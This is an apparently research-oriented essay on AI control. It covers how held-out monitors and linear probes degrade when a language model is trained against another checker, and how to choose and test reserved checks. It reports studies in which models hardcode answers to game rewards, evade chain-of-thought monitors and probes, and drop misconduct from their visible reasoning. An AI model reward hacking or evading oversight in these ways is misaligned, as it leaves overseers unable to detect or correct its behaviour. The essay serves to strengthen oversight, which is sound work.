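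Two overseers can share a blind spot from the start, or training can make both fail, and either problem can occur without the other. For example, two CoT monitors might make unrelated mistakes at first but both fail once the model's reasoning stops mentioning the misconduct. Two probes with the same blind spot might still catch everything after training that they caught before it.

### How shared blind spots weaken a second check

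MacDermott noted in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good detector. This depends heavily on their independence. In the earlier example with 100 training runs, checkers A and B each independently missed 10% of the 20 misaligned models. Now suppose B still misses 10% overall, but its misses overlap more with A's. The table shows what share of the models developers keep are misaligned.

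| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Discard whatever A or B flags | Train against A, then discard what B flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated mistakes) | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| 100% | 2.7% | 11.5% |

A developer who has only one checker and never trains against it ends up with 2.6%. Training against A and holding out B is therefore worse than that once B misses more than about a fifth of what A misses. Overlap does more harm after training because A then misses all 11 remaining misaligned models, up from 2 before.

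Both checkers catch 90% of misaligned models in every row, so their accuracy doesn't show how much their misses overlap. To measure that, developers have to run both on the same labeled examples and count the cases that both miss.

Checkers often share blind spots because they learned from the same data. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that seemed to identify perfectly whether a model was reasoning deductively, inductively or abductively. But the examples of each kind of reasoning came from different datasets, and the probes had learned to recognize the datasets' formats. When the researchers removed the effect of format, accuracy fell to chance. Ten probes fitted to those datasets would probably have agreed with one another while all making this same mistake.

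Text monitors can have the same problem. According to *A False Average* (2026), a good average score can hide a group of cases on which several chain-of-thought monitors do badly. A different kind of checker may help. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested methods of reading chains of thought on seven tasks, using data unlike what the methods were fitted to. Probes and a simple method based on word frequencies did slightly better on average than language-model monitors. That makes them reasonable candidates for a second check, but average scores don't show whether they catch the cases that language models miss.

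### Optimizing against one checker can degrade another

Researchers at Aether Research measured how checkers degrade together in *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B in the programming environment from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where hardcoding the expected answer earns full reward. In each run, they tracked six checkers and used one as a penalty. Four were monitors built from two language models, one weaker and one stronger, each reading either the output alone or the output and the chain of thought. The other two were linear probes on a frozen copy of the original model.

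The researchers distinguish evasion from degradation. A policy evades a checker if its cheating scores lower than before, which can put it below a threshold chosen before training. A checker degrades if it gets worse at separating cheating from honest work, measured by

d′ = (mean score of cheating − mean score of honest work) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of zero means the checker does no better than chance.

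Training against the weaker monitors also degraded the probes. Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, though the error bars are wide. But training against the stronger monitors made most of the other checkers better at recognizing cheating. Most checkers also degraded slightly when training used no penalty.

In one run against a weaker monitor, a stronger monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81. The weaker monitors and the probes fell to chance. The weaker monitors no longer scored cheating as suspicious, the stronger ones had started to score honest work as suspicious, and the probes scored everything as suspicious. Developers would probably notice a sudden rise in false alarms, but they could easily mistake falling suspicion scores for better behavior.

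Evasion spread between checkers more than degradation did, so a held-out check that gives cheating lower scores may still be useful if developers choose a new threshold after training.

These results come from a few dozen runs with one model in one environment, and the researchers say they couldn't have predicted which checkers would degrade together. Their probes read a frozen copy of the model, so representation drift can't explain the results, but this also made the probes more like text monitors than probes on the policy's own activations would be.

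### Fitting new probes to a trained model

Wehner and Fritz tested held-out and new probes on Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no safety training. The model responded to toxic online comments, and a text classifier labeled each response as toxic or not. The researchers fitted each linear probe to 500 labeled responses, always at the same layer. They trained the model with some of these probes and held out two others. Afterward, they fitted two new probes to the trained model's activations.

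In the main experiment, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and a checker picked the best and worst. The model then trained on these pairs with DPO, so no gradient passed through the probes. Before training, 23% of its responses were toxic.

| What picked the responses | Toxic responses | AUROC of probes used in training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
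| Text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Probes did worst on the model that had been trained without them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferences based on a probe encourage the model to keep the features the probe reads. Noise could also explain much of the difference, because they trained each model only once and few of each model's responses were toxic. If an AUROC of 0.87 comes from 11 toxic and 89 harmless responses, its standard error is about 0.07.

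They also fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with a penalty whose gradient passed through a probe. Held-out probes scored about 0.945, compared with 0.957 without the penalty, and new probes scored between 0.957 and 0.973. But 35% of responses were toxic with the penalty and 38% without it, so the penalty may have been too weak to show what happens when training against a probe works.

Wehner and Fritz considered their probes diverse because the cosine similarity between their directions averaged only 0.25. But random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so these probes were much more alike than random directions would be. Training against more probes of the same kind can make the remaining ones less independent. If training moves the activations one unit against one probe's direction, another probe's reading falls by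 0.25. The average of ten such directions has a length of √((10 + 90 × 0.25)/100), or about 0.57, so moving the activations one unit against that average lowers a held-out probe's reading by 0.25/0.57, or about 0.44.

Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen put much more pressure on probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). Their experiment comes close to the one missing from the dispute between Nanda and his commenter about refreshing probes. They started with two models that complied with harmful requests and trained them using gradients passed directly from probes that detected harmfulness. They froze the probes in some runs, kept updating them in others, and refitted them from scratch after every step in the rest.

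The frozen probes soon stopped flagging anything, although the models still complied with many harmful requests. Updating the probes made the models much less harmful, but the models often produced garbled text or answered a different question instead of refusing. New linear probes fitted after training had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.90 in all the runs, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The frozen probes had failed because training shifted harmful and harmless activations in the same direction, which moved the harmful ones to the unflagged side of the threshold but kept the two groups separate.

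This is good evidence that breaking one probe doesn't necessarily make a concept unreadable. But when the researchers refitted the probes from scratch at every step, some later layers became harder to read after only 50 steps, which may be an early sign of the damage Nanda fears. Also, the main test of the new probes used responses from a dataset, and a model might represent harm clearly when it reads such responses but represent its own harmful responses differently.

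A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guessed that the direct gradient would mostly break the probe it passes through, while RL would teach the model behavior that defeats many probes. Results from Zurich and Aether fit this guess, but the projects differed in too many ways to confirm it. In Zurich, the direct gradient broke the frozen probes but left new ones working, whereas Aether's reward-only penalties degraded checkers that took no part in training. Blocking the gradient may therefore protect the probe used in training without protecting the held-out one, because the policy can still change its text, which affects every checker.

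### When the reasoning stops showing the misconduct

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested whether probes can find misbehavior that a CoT monitor no longer detects. The researchers rewarded open models for both completing a task and satisfying a CoT monitor. They used basic programming problems that the models could solve honestly and a second environment, Largest Island, where only cheating earned reward. After the monitor had failed, linear probes on activations from the reasoning still caught most of the cheating.

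High recall alone doesn't show that a probe works, because a probe that flags everything has perfect recall. This matters especially in Largest Island, where a successful policy always cheats and may leave few honest responses to test the probe on. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses a better measure, which multiplies the share of misbehavior caught by the share of good behavior passed. A probe that catches 95% of cheating but passes only 40% of honest work scores 0.38, and one that flags everything scores zero. The ICML paper also found that cheating weakened the relationship between activations during reasoning and those during the answer, so developers may need a separate probe for each.

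Some researchers conclude that training against probes is safer than training against chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors. Developers can hold out probes fitted to other layers and other data, and they can fit new ones after training. A bound derived by Anwar and colleagues implies that if the misconduct disappears from the CoT, no other CoT monitor will find it there. A monitor that reads the agent's code or actions might still catch it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) investigates whether further training can make the reasoning informative again.

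A large collection of probes may offer less protection than it seems. Neighboring layers carry much of the same information, and all linear probes assume that a concept lies along a direction in the activations. *Toy model of activation obfuscation* gives theoretical and experimental evidence that training can defeat linear probes in at least some small networks. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites studies in which evasion carried over to probes that weren't used in training. A held-out probe that is nonlinear or learned from different data is probably more independent than one that differs only in using a neighboring layer.

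New probes also need labels, which a CoT monitor can't supply when the misconduct no longer shows in the reasoning. A program can identify cheating in an environment with a known loophole, but not scheming. Developers could instruct a model to misbehave and use its responses as examples, but *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout* cites evidence that monitors trained on prompted cheating may miss cheating that RL produces. Probes therefore have the clearest advantage for faults that developers can verify another way.

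### How repeated validation becomes a training signal

Developers can also make a held-out check less independent by using it too often. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of the coding agent on 100 scenarios each, and every version has a true misbehavior rate of 10%. By chance, the version with the best result will misbehave in only about 4 or 5 of its scenarios. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the agent will look about twice as safe as it is.

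Statisticians have studied this problem for ordinary data analysis. According to *The Generic Holdout*, researchers can use a dataset of n examples to answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n if they choose all the questions in advance. If they base each question on earlier answers, the number grows only in proportion to n. The algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* raises this to n², so doubling the examples allows four times as many questions. Feldman (2015), in *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting*, explained that the algorithm is based on revealing nothing about the held-out data and adding a little noise to each result.

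For a safety check, this would mean telling the training team only whether a model passed. That makes faults hard to fix, because engineers need to see what went wrong. In a plan on Anthropic's alignment blog, developers audit a model at several points in training, look for the cause of any misalignment, rewind and try again, so each attempt uses what earlier audits revealed. One researcher in a discussion on Redwood Research's blog would use a detector to choose between plausible training methods but avoid training against it directly, and accepts that even this could make the detector much less likely to work.

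Noise and secrecy protect only against overfitting to particular scenarios. If a checker always misses one kind of cheating, testing on new scenarios won't reveal that cheating. When developers keep every change that improves the score, they will keep changes that replace visible cheating with the kind the checker misses.

In an Anthropic project, an AI system searched for ways to fix alignment failures. It tried to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The researchers held out another benchmark that it never saw, so the system couldn't optimize against that benchmark. But if people then use the held-out scores to choose among the system's methods, they will need another benchmark to evaluate the one they choose.

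### Choosing and testing the reserved checks

Developers who want to train against one checker and rely on another could do the following.

1. Before training, run every candidate on the same labeled examples. Reserve at least one that rarely misses what the training checker misses, and that differs from it in both the evidence it reads and the source of its labels. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* warns that ordinary training data may already contain examples of a test, so a check can be compromised even if nobody trains on it deliberately.
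2. Train a small model against the chosen checker and a second copy without it, then compare how the reserved checks change. Small models may not predict what happens in large ones, but a check that fails here is a poor choice.
3. During the main run, consult the reserved checks a few times on a schedule fixed in advance, and use the results only to decide whether to stop. Aether found that checks usually degrade gradually, so this could catch the problem early. Adjusting the training after each look would turn the checks into training signals.
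4. After training, fit new probes at several layers, using new labeled examples that include the finished model's own outputs. Test them on another kind of data too. In the Zurich and Tübingen project, deception probes scored 0.99 on familiar data but only 0.73 on a different honesty test, even before training.
5. Keep a record of every decision that relied on a reserved check, and replace the check once it has influenced many of them.

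Comparing old and new probes on known examples of misconduct can help to identify what changed.

| Old probe after training | New probe | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores, but still separates good from bad | Works | Scores have shifted | Choose a new threshold |
| No longer separates them | Works | The model encodes the concept differently | Replace the old probe |
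| No longer separates them | Fails | Linear probes can't read the concept, or the labels are poor | Check the labels and use another kind of checker |

A low average score from the checker used in training can't replace this comparison. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* reports training runs that differed only in random seed and ended with similarly low scores, although cheating was rare in some runs and almost constant in others.

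The comparison also requires enough examples of real misconduct, and a mostly well-behaved model rarely produces them. Even if a reserved check catches all 30 known cases, its true miss rate could be nearly 10%. Developers may have to search many outputs or build environments that elicit misconduct before they can tell whether the check still works.
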